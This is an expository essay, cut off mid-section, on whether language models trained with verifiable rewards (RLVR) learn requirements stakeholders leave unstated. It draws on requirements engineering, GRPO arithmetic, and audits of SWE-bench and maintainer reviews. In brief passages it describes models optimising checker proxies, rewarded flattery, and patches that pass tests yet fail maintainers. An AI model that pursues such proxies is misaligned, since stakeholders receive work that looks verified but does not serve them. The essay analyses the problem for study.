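# Can models trained on verifiable rewards learn what stakeholders actually mean?

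## Verifiable rewards and unstated intent

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having a program score its attempts at a task and making high-scoring attempts more likely. This program, the checker, may compare a final answer with a known one, run tests on code, or check each step of a formal proof. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use the method successfully and says the rest of the industry soon made it a priority.

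A model's stakeholders are the people who commission, use or maintain its work. They seldom write down everything they need, and a checker can score only what someone has turned into a check. It is therefore unclear whether long training against checkers makes a model any better at finding out what its instructions leave out.

### One training step

RLVR comes late in a model's training. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of it (pretraining), and then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The imitation stage matters because reinforcement learning needs attempts that are well-formed enough to grade. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on running RLVR with a handful of GPUs, explains that a model fresh from pretraining may respond to a question about the capital of France with more quiz questions, because one quiz question usually follows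 another in its training text.

In each training step, the trainer samples several answers to one prompt from the model, which differ because sampling involves chance. The checker then scores each answer. In Lambert's example, the prompt is to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The checker extracts the final number from the response, compares it with 77, and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs the model's program against a list of tests and usually gives 1 only if every test passes, though some set-ups give partial credit based on the share of tests passed.

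The algorithm next compares each attempt with the average of its group. If the group has G attempts with rewards R₁ to R_G, and μ is their mean, the group-relative advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − μ

Suppose the model answers the prime-number question four times and gets it right once. The mean reward is 0.25.

| Final answer | Reward | Advantage (reward − mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | 1 | +0.75 |
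| 78 (counts 1 as a prime) | 0 | −0.25 |
| 75 (leaves out 2) | 0 | −0.25 |
| 58 (stops at 17) | 0 | −0.25 |

The update makes every token, or word fragment, in the first attempt more likely and those in the other three less likely, by an amount that depends on the advantage. If three attempts had been right and one wrong, each right one would have had an advantage of +0.25 and the wrong one −0.75. The trainer repeats this over many prompts, often using the same ones more than once.

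The most common algorithm of this family, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards. In the example, σ is about 0.43, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update for a prompt equals σ multiplied by the contrast between the right and the wrong attempts. With k correct attempts out of G, σ = √(k(G − k))/G. σ peaks when half the attempts succeed and falls to zero when they all succeed or all fail, so the model learns nothing from a unanimous group, with or without the division. Such groups are common. For a large collection of mathematics problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

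The score is therefore the only information about an attempt's quality that the update uses. In another of Lambert's examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, with no stated requirement that it be fast. The sample answer, a function that calls itself twice, passes all three tests, which go no higher than the tenth number. To compute the fiftieth, it would make about 40 billion calls. A version with a simple loop would finish at once but earn the same reward of 1.

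### Checkers and human preferences

An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), bases its reward on people's judgements. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second neural network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and that prediction is the score. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no single correct answer and needs a score that reflects clarity and completeness as well as accuracy. A rater can also reward an answer for handling something the prompt never mentioned, which a checker will do only if its author thought of it beforehand. However, *What Broke & Why* observes that a learned judge, such as a reward model, can give high scores to flattery and padding. A checker is immune to both, but it may measure only a proxy for the goal, in which case training optimizes for the proxy.

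Deployed models are generally trained on both human preferences and verifiable rewards. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an openly released model whose developers used reinforcement learning to train separate expert versions in areas including mathematics, code and human preference, then merged their abilities into one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions workers who help improve the company's models by choosing between outputs, as well as reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists both human-preference data and reinforcement learning data, and mentions theorem proving. One exception is the model in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), whose developers used RLVR rather than RLHF in the reinforcement learning stage because a program could check responses to every prompt in their training set.

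This mixture makes it hard to tell why a released assistant asks, or fails to ask, a sensible question about an unclear request. The behaviour may come from either kind of training or from the pretraining that preceded both. Isolating the effect of verifiable rewards requires comparing models that differ in their use of those rewards and as little as possible in other ways.

### A retry module that charges twice

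*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a checkout that keeps timing out. The project's owner asks a coding agent, a language model that reads and edits a codebase and runs commands, to "Add a retry module to pay again". Retrying makes sense if a timeout means that the payment failed, but the request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost on its way back. An agent that builds what the owner described will charge those customers a second time.

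The instruction carries the stated requirements: after a timeout, try the payment again. The true requirements are everything the work must satisfy to serve the stakeholder's purpose, whether or not anyone has said it. Here they include the rule that each order leads to exactly one charge. The specification gap is the difference between the two. Liu and colleagues write the true requirements as a set of yes-or-no conditions r₁ to rₙ on the finished project x, each worth 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not, and define the outcome as their product:

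U(x) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

If any one condition fails, the product is zero. The retry module fails if it charges twice, even if it is tidy, well documented, and waits a reasonable time between attempts.

The owner in this story wrote the instruction from an incomplete and partly wrong understanding of their own system, and was not withholding anything. If the agent had asked whether the timed-out payments had failed, the owner might well have said yes. Liu and colleagues give a similar case, in which a user proposes splitting database text at every comma even though some of the quoted values contain commas. The specification gap also covers the more ordinary situation in which stakeholders know what they need but do not mention it.

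Incomplete instructions appear to be common. Liu and colleagues had annotators read 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents, and the annotators judged that 56% of the opening instructions left out something that later proved necessary. This figure is a rough estimate, because the sample is small and the annotators had hindsight.

### Where the missing requirement is

What an agent ought to do about a gap depends on where it could find the missing piece.

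Some of what people leave unsaid is standard practice in the field. A programmer who has worked on payments knows that retries should stop after a few attempts and that card numbers should not be logged. The project may not state these rules anywhere, and its owner may never have thought about them. Such rules may appear many times in a model's pretraining text, in which case the model only has to apply them unprompted.

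An agent can find other requirements in the project's files and behaviour. It can use general knowledge to anticipate that a response might be lost, but it has to read the logs, or run the code and watch what happens, to learn that lost responses are the usual cause of timeouts in this system. In the incomplete sessions they examined, the annotators judged that an agent could have inferred about 52% of the useful later requirements from material it already had, such as the state of the project or an error message.

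Other requirements are only in the stakeholder's head. The owner of the checkout may refuse to let a customer wait longer than ten seconds, or may want a person to look at every large order before a second attempt. No log records this, so the agent must ask or guess. Liu and colleagues assign several earlier benchmarks to this group. In one, HiL-Bench, the agent cannot get past certain obstacles until a stand-in for the user supplies the answer.

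Sometimes the requirement does not exist yet. The owner looks at the finished checkout page, sees the words "payment pending", and decides on the spot that they will alarm customers. If asked on the first day, the owner would have had no opinion. Liu and colleagues cite two projects, DiscoverLLM and Interactive Task Alignment, that simulate users whose intentions form during the conversation. With such users, it helps to show an early version that is easy to change. The double charge is different because the business needed single charges from the beginning. The owner was just as unaware of that problem, but an investigation could have established the requirement before anyone saw a result.

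Double charging is a well-known hazard in payment software, so a model might guard against it from general knowledge, without reading any logs. This makes success harder to interpret, because the same correct module could come from recall or from investigation. The difference matters because a model that relies on recall will do badly on a project whose peculiarities aren't in any textbook.

### Ability, inclination and reward

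Whether models trained on verifiable rewards can learn what stakeholders mean is three separate questions. Can the model infer the intent from the evidence it has or could get? Does it try to without being told to? Does training reward it for doing so? The answers can differ, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

*What Broke & Why* gives an example of ability without inclination. Developers fine-tuned a model on expert records of web research, hundreds of which showed a person getting thin results and searching again. On a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. The book argues that the model could search twice but had never learned when a second search was worthwhile. That distinction is fair, although exposure to examples doesn't quite prove ability. Because the model had learned by imitation, the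 episode is not evidence against RLVR, and the book offers it as a reason to use reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues find that leading models often fail with partial instructions at tasks they complete with full ones, so skill at a task is not enough when some of the intent is unstated.

Reinforcement learning may change a model's tendencies more than its abilities. *What Broke & Why* reports a set of training runs in which accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The model had become more reliable at producing solutions it could already reach. This is only one set of small-scale runs, and larger ones may behave differently. If the pattern holds for unstated requirements, training could still be useful, since a model that occasionally checks the logs might learn to do so routinely.

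That depends on what the reward measures. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the retry task, and in one of them it reads the logs and guards against a second charge. If the tests check only that the module handles a timeout without crashing, all four attempts pass, the mean reward is 1, and every advantage is zero, so training does not reinforce the extra care. If a test requires a new charge after every timeout, only the careful attempt fails, and its advantage is −0.75. If the test instead requires one charge per order, only the careful attempt passes, and its advantage is +0.75. The model and the instruction are the same in all three cases. Scoring can also affect whether a model admits that it does not know. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models tend to abstain less often after RLVR.

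Even a reward for the right behavior has no effect until the model produces that behavior at least once. Suppose the tests do include the single-charge rule, and the model passes by consulting the logs in 5% of its attempts. The chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so about two groups in three would leave the model unchanged. *What Broke & Why* describes a cruder form of this problem with a search agent, which needed a round of imitation training before it produced anything well-formed enough to grade.

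## Why written requirements leave out what people need

Software teams built the wrong thing from incomplete instructions long before language models wrote code. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that studies how to find out what a system must do and record it. Its practitioners call the first step elicitation, because clients can rarely just hand over a complete list. They would recognize the shop owner who asks for a module to retry timed-out payments without knowing that those payments went through.

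### What people know but do not say

The field takes its central idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". *Knowns and Unknowns* (Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, 2023) applies this to experts, who cannot put into words much of what long experience teaches them. Requirements engineers use the term tacit knowledge more loosely. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) includes knowledge that stakeholders do not realise they have. *Common Sense Knowledge, Ontology and Text Mining for Implicit Requirements* (Emebo, Varde and Daramola, 2021) covers what seems too obvious to mention, such as the fact that things fall down and not up.

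How an analyst can recover missing information depends on why the stakeholder left it out. If it seemed too obvious to mention, a direct question will usually reveal it. If the stakeholder has never noticed that they know it, they may need an awkward example to make them think of it. If they cannot put it into words, the analyst has to watch them work.

In a 2013 chapter, *Unpacking Tacit Knowledge for Requirements Engineering*, Vincenzo Gervasi and colleagues took their framework from Donald Rumsfeld. As US defense secretary, Rumsfeld had told a press briefing in 2002 about known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Gervasi and colleagues added the missing combination, the unknown known, which a customer knows and withholds from the analyst, usually without meaning to. Alistair Sutcliffe and Pete Sawyer published a related scheme the same year, and Sporsem and colleagues draw on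 both for a grid of what the user and the developer each know. For the checkout, it might look like this:

| | Developer is aware | Developer is unaware |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner is aware** | Known known: the checkout keeps timing out | Unknown known: a member of staff looks over every large order |
| **Owner is unaware** | Known unknown: some timed-out payments may have gone through, and the developer has yet to look | Unknown unknown: nobody suspects that they went through |

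Both cells in the bottom row concern the same payments. They differ only in whether the developer knows enough about payments in general to be suspicious. Background knowledge can therefore help a developer identify a question about an unknown unknown before anyone has spoken to the owner.

### Specifications and the world

Some requirements fail because of an assumption about the world that nobody thought to state. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the standard account in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They distinguish the machine (the computer system to be built) from its environment (the part of the real world that matters to the project). Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the environment. A specification is more restricted and gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything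 more about the environment.

Let R stand for the requirements, S for the specification and W for the domain assumptions, which are the things people take to be true of the environment whatever the machine does. The specification is adequate if

S, W ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from S and W together. S alone is almost never enough, because customers want something to happen in the world and the machine controls only a small part of it. Zave says of the paper that, where requirements are concerned, the environment is "the only thing".

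Jackson's best-known example is an airliner landing. Reverse thrust slows a plane on the runway but would be disastrous in the air, so software decides when the pilots can use it. The software has no direct view of the runway. It receives pulses from a sensor on the wheels. In simplified form, the reasoning behind the design is:

- R: reverse thrust is available exactly when the plane is moving on the runway.
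- S: the software makes reverse thrust available exactly when it receives wheel pulses.
- W₁: pulses arrive exactly when the wheels are turning.
- W₂: the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway.

S links reverse thrust to the pulses, W₁ links the pulses to the turning wheels, and W₂ links the turning wheels to movement on the runway. R follows logically from these three statements. In 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 landed on a wet runway and its wheels aquaplaned, skimming over the water. The plane was moving on the runway, but its wheels were not turning as they should, so W₂ was false. Without the expected pulses, the software kept reverse thrust off, as S required, and R was not met.

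The plane overran the runway. Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, report that two people died and 56 were injured, and describe the false assumption as part of the cause. The real control logic was more complicated than these four lines, but an engineer who compared the program with its specification would have found nothing wrong, since the two agreed.

The retry module has the same structure. S is "after a timeout, send the payment again", R is "charge each order once", and W, the assumption that connects them, is that a timeout means the payment failed. The owner never states this assumption because, to the owner, that is what a timeout is. Instructions to a coding agent often give only S and leave the agent to work out R and W. One useful habit that follows from the formula is to ask what would have to be true for the instruction to achieve its purpose, and then check whether it is.

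Failures of this kind seem to cause most serious software accidents. Kang and Shaw cite a National Academies study that traced only 3% of software accidents to bugs in the code, and the rest to usability problems and poor understanding of the requirements. Accidents are an unusual sample, though, since most software failures are less serious.

### What practitioners report

For ordinary projects, the largest source is NaPiRE (Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering), a series of practitioner surveys that began in 2012. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner et al., 2016) analyses the 2014/15 round, which 228 companies in ten countries completed. The researchers invited one person from each company, or from each autonomous unit of a large one, to choose the five most critical problems from a list of 21 taken from earlier studies. The most common choice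 was "incomplete and/or hidden requirements" (109 companies, 48%), followed by communication flaws between the team and the customer (41%) and moving targets, meaning goals or requirements that keep changing (33%). Only incomplete or hidden requirements ranked in the top three for every combination of company size and development method that the researchers compared.

Brazil supplied 74 of the 228 companies and lowered the overall share. *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017) gives the share among Brazilian companies as 42%, which leaves about 51% for the other nine countries combined. A third round in 2018 collected data from 42 countries, but the questionnaire had changed so much that not every area can be compared directly, according to *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation* (2019).

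Incomplete or hidden requirements were the most common problem, and 43 of the 109 companies that chose them (39%) called them a major cause of project failure. The share was higher for communication flaws with the customer (48%) and moving targets (51%). Hidden requirements more typically led to late delivery, rework after release and poor quality. A quarter of the companies also said that stakeholders have difficulty separating what they need from a solution they already have in mind, as the retry module illustrates.

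For *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), Palomares, Franch and colleagues interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish companies about one finished project each. Ten (42%) said stakeholders had struggled to understand or articulate their needs and priorities, and 12 said the needs had changed during the project. One described a clear case of tacit knowledge, in which the stakeholders "took it for granted" that the developers would build certain things, never said so, and found them missing at the end.

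Only two of the 24 said that real end users had taken part directly. The customer, who commissions the system but may never use it, took part directly in 15 projects. Some needs probably went unstated because nobody had spoken to the people who had them.

All of this evidence is self-reported, and Méndez Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that surveys reveal perceptions. Respondents can count a hidden requirement only if it eventually came to light, which suggests an undercount. But listing the problem as an option may prompt people to choose it. We therefore can't tell from these answers what proportion of the true requirements a typical document leaves out. The respondents' explanations for why requirements stay hidden are weaker evidence still, because they most often blamed the team's weak qualifications and lack of experience, which is a natural explanation to give after a project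 has gone badly.

### Measuring what gets lost

Aranda, Dieste and Juristo (2024) checked the part about experience in *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process*. Between 2007 and 2016, 134 people, mostly master's students but also some practitioners and researchers, acted as analysts in 148 sessions. Each analyst usually interviewed a stand-in client for 30 minutes about either a messaging application or a battery-recycling process, then had 90 minutes to write down everything they had learned. Aranda and her colleagues had divided each subject into just over 50 elements and counted how many appeared in each report.

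More experienced analysts did not clearly do better. Only 19 of the participants had five or more years of requirements experience, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. Still, the result does not support the respondents who blamed inexperience.

For the last 24 participants, the researchers replaced the client with a recording that described the whole subject. These participants could pause and replay the recording. They wrote a report and then answered a questionnaire about the same material.

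| How analysts learned and recorded the material | Messaging | Battery recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Interview, then written report | 35% | 42% |
| Full recording, then written report | 35% | 56% |
| Full recording, then questionnaire | 71% | 67% |

Analysts who had heard every element of the messaging application wrote down about a third of them, but could supply about 70% when answering a questionnaire. Some of that difference arises because people recall more when prompted, and the groups were small (ten people for messaging and 14 for recycling). But much of the loss evidently occurred because analysts didn't write down things they knew.

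The stand-in clients in these sessions had a checklist of every element and were trained in how to answer questions about it, so none of their knowledge was tacit. Written requirements would therefore be incomplete even if every stakeholder could explain everything, because analysts do not ask about all of it or write down all they hear. Analysts tended to record the central elements, such as the battery and the machine that sorts it, along with closely connected ones, and to miss more distantly related ones.

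### Following surveyors onto ships

Sporsem and colleagues studied users who had many chances to explain what they needed but still left out a great deal. DNV certifies ships and employs about 1,000 surveyors to inspect them on board. It was replacing the software the surveyors use to plan inspections and report faults. The developers had held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and tested features with them over video every two or three months. The researchers interviewed nine people, including developers, managers and surveyors, and then spent more than 80 hours shadowing surveyors, crawling through storage tanks and climbing crane towers with them.

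Within minutes of boarding, one surveyor decided to check every light certified for explosive environments, and he found numerous faults. He called this a "gut feeling" that could be learned only through years of experience, which comes close to the kind of knowledge Polanyi described. Yet at least part of it could be put into words. Because the researchers were on board and could ask about particular decisions, they were able to list some of the clues surveyors use: how fresh the paint is, whether the deck is tidy, what state the lights are in, and whether the crew seem under stress.

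Other omissions were easy to state. DNV added a chat function, hoping to save surveyors' discussions of difficult problems for others to use. But the surveyors used chat only for simple matters and phoned each other about the hard ones, because calls caused fewer misunderstandings. The old checklists had marked new items in red, but a later system dropped the marking.

Surveyors also had to wait for short, unpredictable periods, for instance while the crew measured the gas in a tank, and would have used this time to record faults. But the reporting application required so many taps that they took photographs or wrote notes by hand instead. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the application worked as specified, but its design relied on a false W, the assumption that users had time to go through the menus. In interviews, surveyors had described a simpler and more orderly job than the one they did.

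Sporsem and colleagues classify the problem with the menus as unknown to users, even though the surveyors found the menus cumbersome. Perhaps the surveyors had not realised that the breaks mattered. The grid is useful for thinking about who might be missing what, but real cases do not always fit into one cell. The study also covers only one company, which helped to pay for the research, and it did not measure whether the software improved as a result.

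### Structured questions, ambiguity and prototypes

Watching people for days is expensive, so most teams rely on talking to them. A systematic review of elicitation techniques by Alan Davis and colleagues (2006) found that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective methods and did better than several that were more elaborate, such as card sorting. It too found no clear benefit from the analyst's experience.

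Aranda and colleagues review some experiments that suggest why structure helps. Agarwal and Tanniru had 20 graduate students and ten practitioners draw out the rules for a resource allocation decision. Students who used a structured interview drew out more than practitioners who improvised their questions. The structure came from an existing model of how businesses make decisions, so it gave the students domain knowledge in the form of questions. Pitts and Browne asked 54 practising analysts to gather requirements for an online grocery shop, and found that specific prompts about procedure increased the number and completeness of the requirements. A language model with general knowledge of a field might likewise be able to ask the right questions without knowing any of a particular client's answers.

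Alessio Ferrari and colleagues argue that ambiguity in interviews can be useful, although interviewers are usually taught to avoid it. *LLMREI* (2025), a paper on automating requirements interviews with language models, lists the four types they identify: general ambiguity, multiple understandings, incorrect disambiguation (the analyst settles on the wrong meaning) and correct disambiguation (the analyst settles on the right one). An unclear remark can mean that the speaker is relying on something the listener does not know. Suppose the checkout's owner says that only "failed" payments should be retried, and the analyst asks which ones count as failed. The owner replies, "Anything that isn't marked as paid when we reconcile the accounts at night", and the analyst learns of a nightly process that nobody had mentioned.

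An analyst who had assumed the usual meaning without asking would have had a smoother conversation but missed the reconciliation. *LLMREI* notes that ambiguity often just leads to misinterpretation, so it helps only if someone notices it. This is a reason for concern about models that assume the most probable meaning of every vague phrase.

A prototype gives people something to react to. Barry Boehm, whose spiral model of the late 1980s made prototyping a regular part of development, popularised the acronym IKIWISI, for "I'll know it when I see it". Recognising that something is wrong is easier than listing in advance everything that would be right. A prototype can also expose an expectation by violating it. Few surveyors would have thought to request red marks on a checklist until they opened one that had none. Palomares and colleagues describe a customer who was moving an old system to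 a new platform and could not say exactly what should change. The answer came only when tests of the new system showed that things did not work as expected, and changes are expensive at that stage.

The setting of a prototype test limits what the test can reveal. DNV's surveyors tried new features on a video call, where they wouldn't be interrupted by gas measurements. Such a session can show that a menu is confusing, but it is unlikely to show that the menu takes too long to use during a short break on deck.

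### Are unstated needs missing from the training data?

Breaux and Singhal argue that language models' accuracy on tasks involving tacit knowledge is "likely to be poor", and that models will be more prone to make things up on these tasks. They reason that a model's accuracy in answering questions is proportional to the number of relevant documents in its pretraining data, and that web text, audio and video are unlikely to capture needs that people have never spoken or written down. Two years earlier, Kang and Shaw had predicted that tacit knowledge would prevent the complete automation of requirements work.

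The second premise generalizes too quickly from what one person leaves out to what everyone leaves out. A requirement that one client omits, like the limit on retries, may be standard practice that others have written down. *ReqBrain* (Habib, Graziotin and Wagner, 2025) relies on this when it proposes that models use their broad knowledge across fields to suggest requirements missing from a specification. Emebo and colleagues' account of common-sense knowledge supports both sides. Many people share this knowledge and could have written it down, but they seldom do because it seems obvious. Professional common sense is probably better documented than the everyday kind, since newcomers have to learn it from somewhere and lapses tend to produce incident reports.

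The DNV findings support this reply only in part. A model might well have learned from text that people prefer to discuss complicated problems by phone, or that a ship's paintwork is a sign of its upkeep. It could have discovered the red marks by examining the old checklists. It is much less likely to have read that these surveyors had a few minutes to record faults while a crew measured gas. Breaux and Singhal's conclusion is most convincing for facts that are specific to one workplace and have left no trace in its files.

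Their first premise is also too narrow to support the conclusion, because it concerns questions that a model answers without looking anything up. A coding agent can recover a fair share of missing requirements from the project itself. Breaux and Singhal say that models will always need retrieval or tools for information outside their training data. They infer their conclusion about tacit requirements but don't test it directly. The closest thing to field evidence in their review is that programmers often report having to add tacit knowledge to a prompt to correct unwanted output. In those cases, the model may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have had it but not applied it without being told to.

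A model can have the right general knowledge and still lack information about what a particular stakeholder wants. Habib and colleagues distinguish elicitation, which draws out unexpressed requirements, from generation, which produces requirements nobody has yet confirmed. In a sample conversation, their fine-tuned model produces the requirements that a car's anti-lock brakes respond within 50 milliseconds and communicate over a CAN bus, a standard vehicle network. A real specification might contain both requirements, but nobody building a car had asked for them.

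The model also suggests that the system should release and reapply the brakes on every wheel except the one that is spinning. This is nearly the reverse of anti-lock braking, which eases the brake on the wheel that is about to lock. The model is small by current standards, and a leading one would be unlikely to make this mistake. But the sentence has the form of a proper requirement, and a hurried reader might accept it. Breaux and Singhal cite research showing that people trust text more when it is easy to read, whether or not it is valid.

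A model eventually has to ask stakeholders questions to find out what they want. Some tools suggest questions to a human interviewer during the conversation. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025), one project in this area, starts from the observation that stakeholders' preferences are often tacit and take significant effort to extract. Other systems conduct the interview themselves. Breaux and Singhal describe an evaluation in which AI agents interviewed simulated stakeholders and made mistakes similar to those of human interviewers.

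If human interviewers' reports capture around 40% of a simple subject, matching them is a modest achievement. A model could do better than people at writing up the interview, where Aranda and colleagues found large losses, because it can check its summary against the full transcript.

The simulated stakeholders are a more serious limitation. A language model playing a client typically works from a brief, so someone has already put into words whatever it holds back. Like the stand-in clients with their checklists, it can answer any question the analyst thinks to ask. An interviewer can score perfectly with such a client and still get only the simplified version of the job from a DNV surveyor.

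## What tests and proof checkers can and cannot certify

A checker is a second, partial specification of the task. Whoever writes it often leaves out requirements for the same reasons the stakeholder left them out of the instruction.

### Checked and unchecked requirements

True success, U, is the product of all the true requirements rᵢ. A checker computes a similar product over C, the smaller set of requirements that it covers:

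R(x) = ∏ rᵢ(x) over the requirements i in C

where R is the reward. Work that meets every true requirement always passes such a checker, but work that passes may still fail the stakeholder.

Suppose a stakeholder has five requirements for a task and the tests cover three of them. A model meets each covered requirement with probability 0.95 and each of the other two with probability 0.5, all independently. It passes the tests 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time and meets all five requirements 0.95³ × 0.5² ≈ 21% of the time, so only a quarter of the attempts that earn the reward give the stakeholder what they need. The table compares this starting point with three ways the model might change.

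| | Each checked requirement met | Each unchecked requirement met | Pass rate | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.5 | 86% | 21% |
| Checked requirements become perfect | 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 25% |
| They become perfect at the others' expense | 1 | 0.4 | 100% | 16% |
| Unchecked requirements improve | 0.95 | 0.95 | 86% | 77% |

A developer who watches only the pass rate would choose the third row over the fourth. The figures are invented and assume independence for simplicity. If the two unchecked requirements always held or failed together, true success at the start would be 43%. The gap between the pass rate and true success would be smaller, but a developer still couldn't infer its size from the pass rate.

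Real checkers can also reject good work because they test for conditions that are not true requirements, such as a particular function name. These formulas leave out this fault.

Checkers also rest on assumptions about the world. Tests for the retry module would run against a simulated payment provider to avoid charging real cards. If the simulation reflects the owner's belief that a timed-out payment never goes through, a module that charges real customers twice passes every test. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the tests check the program against S but do not check whether W is true.

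### Tests that are too strict or too weak

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, has had more scrutiny than most checkers. Each task gives an agent an issue (a bug report or feature request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks it to change the code. The hidden tests come from the pull request (a proposed code change) that the project's developers used to resolve the issue. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass after the agent's change. The rest already pass and should keep passing, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

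OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people on each. They flagged 38.3% for an underspecified issue and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. One serious objection from any of the three was enough to flag a task, so these figures err on the side of flagging. In one task, a user reports that the machine learning library scikit-learn ignores a certain setting and asks whether they are missing something. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning in the exact wording that scikit-learn's developers settled on later, in a discussion the agent never sees.

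OpenAI released the 500 tasks that passed this review as SWE-bench Verified. Its staff later re-examined 138 of them that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the task description did not mention. For example, one pull request fixed three issues, but the task description included only one of them.

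The 59.4% applies only to hard tasks, but it amounts to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 were flawed even after the earlier screening. An audit that starts from failures is also poorly suited to finding tests that are too weak, because those tests let wrong solutions pass and leave no failure to investigate.

A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for both faults in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Human reviewers judged that 9.4% of all tasks had tests that covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass. A parallel review by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%, so even careful reviewers disagree about what a test fails to cover. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and withdrew the recommendation.

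A hidden test of something the issue omits is a defect in a benchmark, but such tests are necessary for teaching a model to recover unstated requirements, provided that the agent could have found the requirement somewhere. The SWE-Bench Pro reviewers made nearly this distinction. The reviewing agents could read the repository, which helped them separate ambiguity that nearby code and conventions would resolve from requirements nobody could reasonably infer. A test that each order is charged only once is fair if the logs show what timeouts mean. But an agent can't discover the name `get_annotation` by investigating, so a test that requires it rewards lucky guesses and memorization.

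### What maintainers reject

A more direct way to estimate what tests leave unchecked is to show work that passed them to someone who has to use or maintain it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, first did this on a small scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports a 38% success rate on the human developers' tests. METR staff then read 15 of the attempts closely and judged none of them ready to merge into the project.

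Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing attempt. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so the passing attempts were useful but unfinished.

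Most of the requirements these attempts missed were public. Both projects are well documented and hold their discussions in public, and METR's staff believed that the issues required no private knowledge. An agent could have seen from neighbouring files that new functions come with documentation and tests.

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. All but 31 of these had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged long before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, to avoid blaming models for disagreement among maintainers.

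After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. They rejected some patches for code quality, such as wordy code or a disregard for the project's standards. They rejected others for breaking other code or failing to fix the reported problem, which the tests were meant to detect.

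The maintainers also reviewed the 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch wrongly rejected in only one issue. This can be consistent with OpenAI's finding that many tests are too strict, because the two reviews measured different things. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing and checked whether a test could reject any good solution, while METR checked only the patches that had been rejected. A patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong for other reasons.

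The current size of the gap between maintainers' scores and test scores is uncertain. The agents in this study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review, and METR thinks better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations have since replaced. Maintainers' scores rose more slowly than test scores, but the difference is not statistically significant when the comparison includes only the leading model of each period.

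A maintainer's approval is a partial check too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 agent-written pull requests after maintainers had merged them. Their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human-written pull requests in the same projects. At the time of merging, pull requests that would later need a fix looked almost the same as the rest.

### Proofs of the wrong theorem

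Checkers come closest to certainty in formal mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author writes a theorem as a formal statement and supplies a proof. A small trusted program called the kernel then checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms. But the kernel has no information about what the author meant, so it cannot detect a statement with the wrong meaning.

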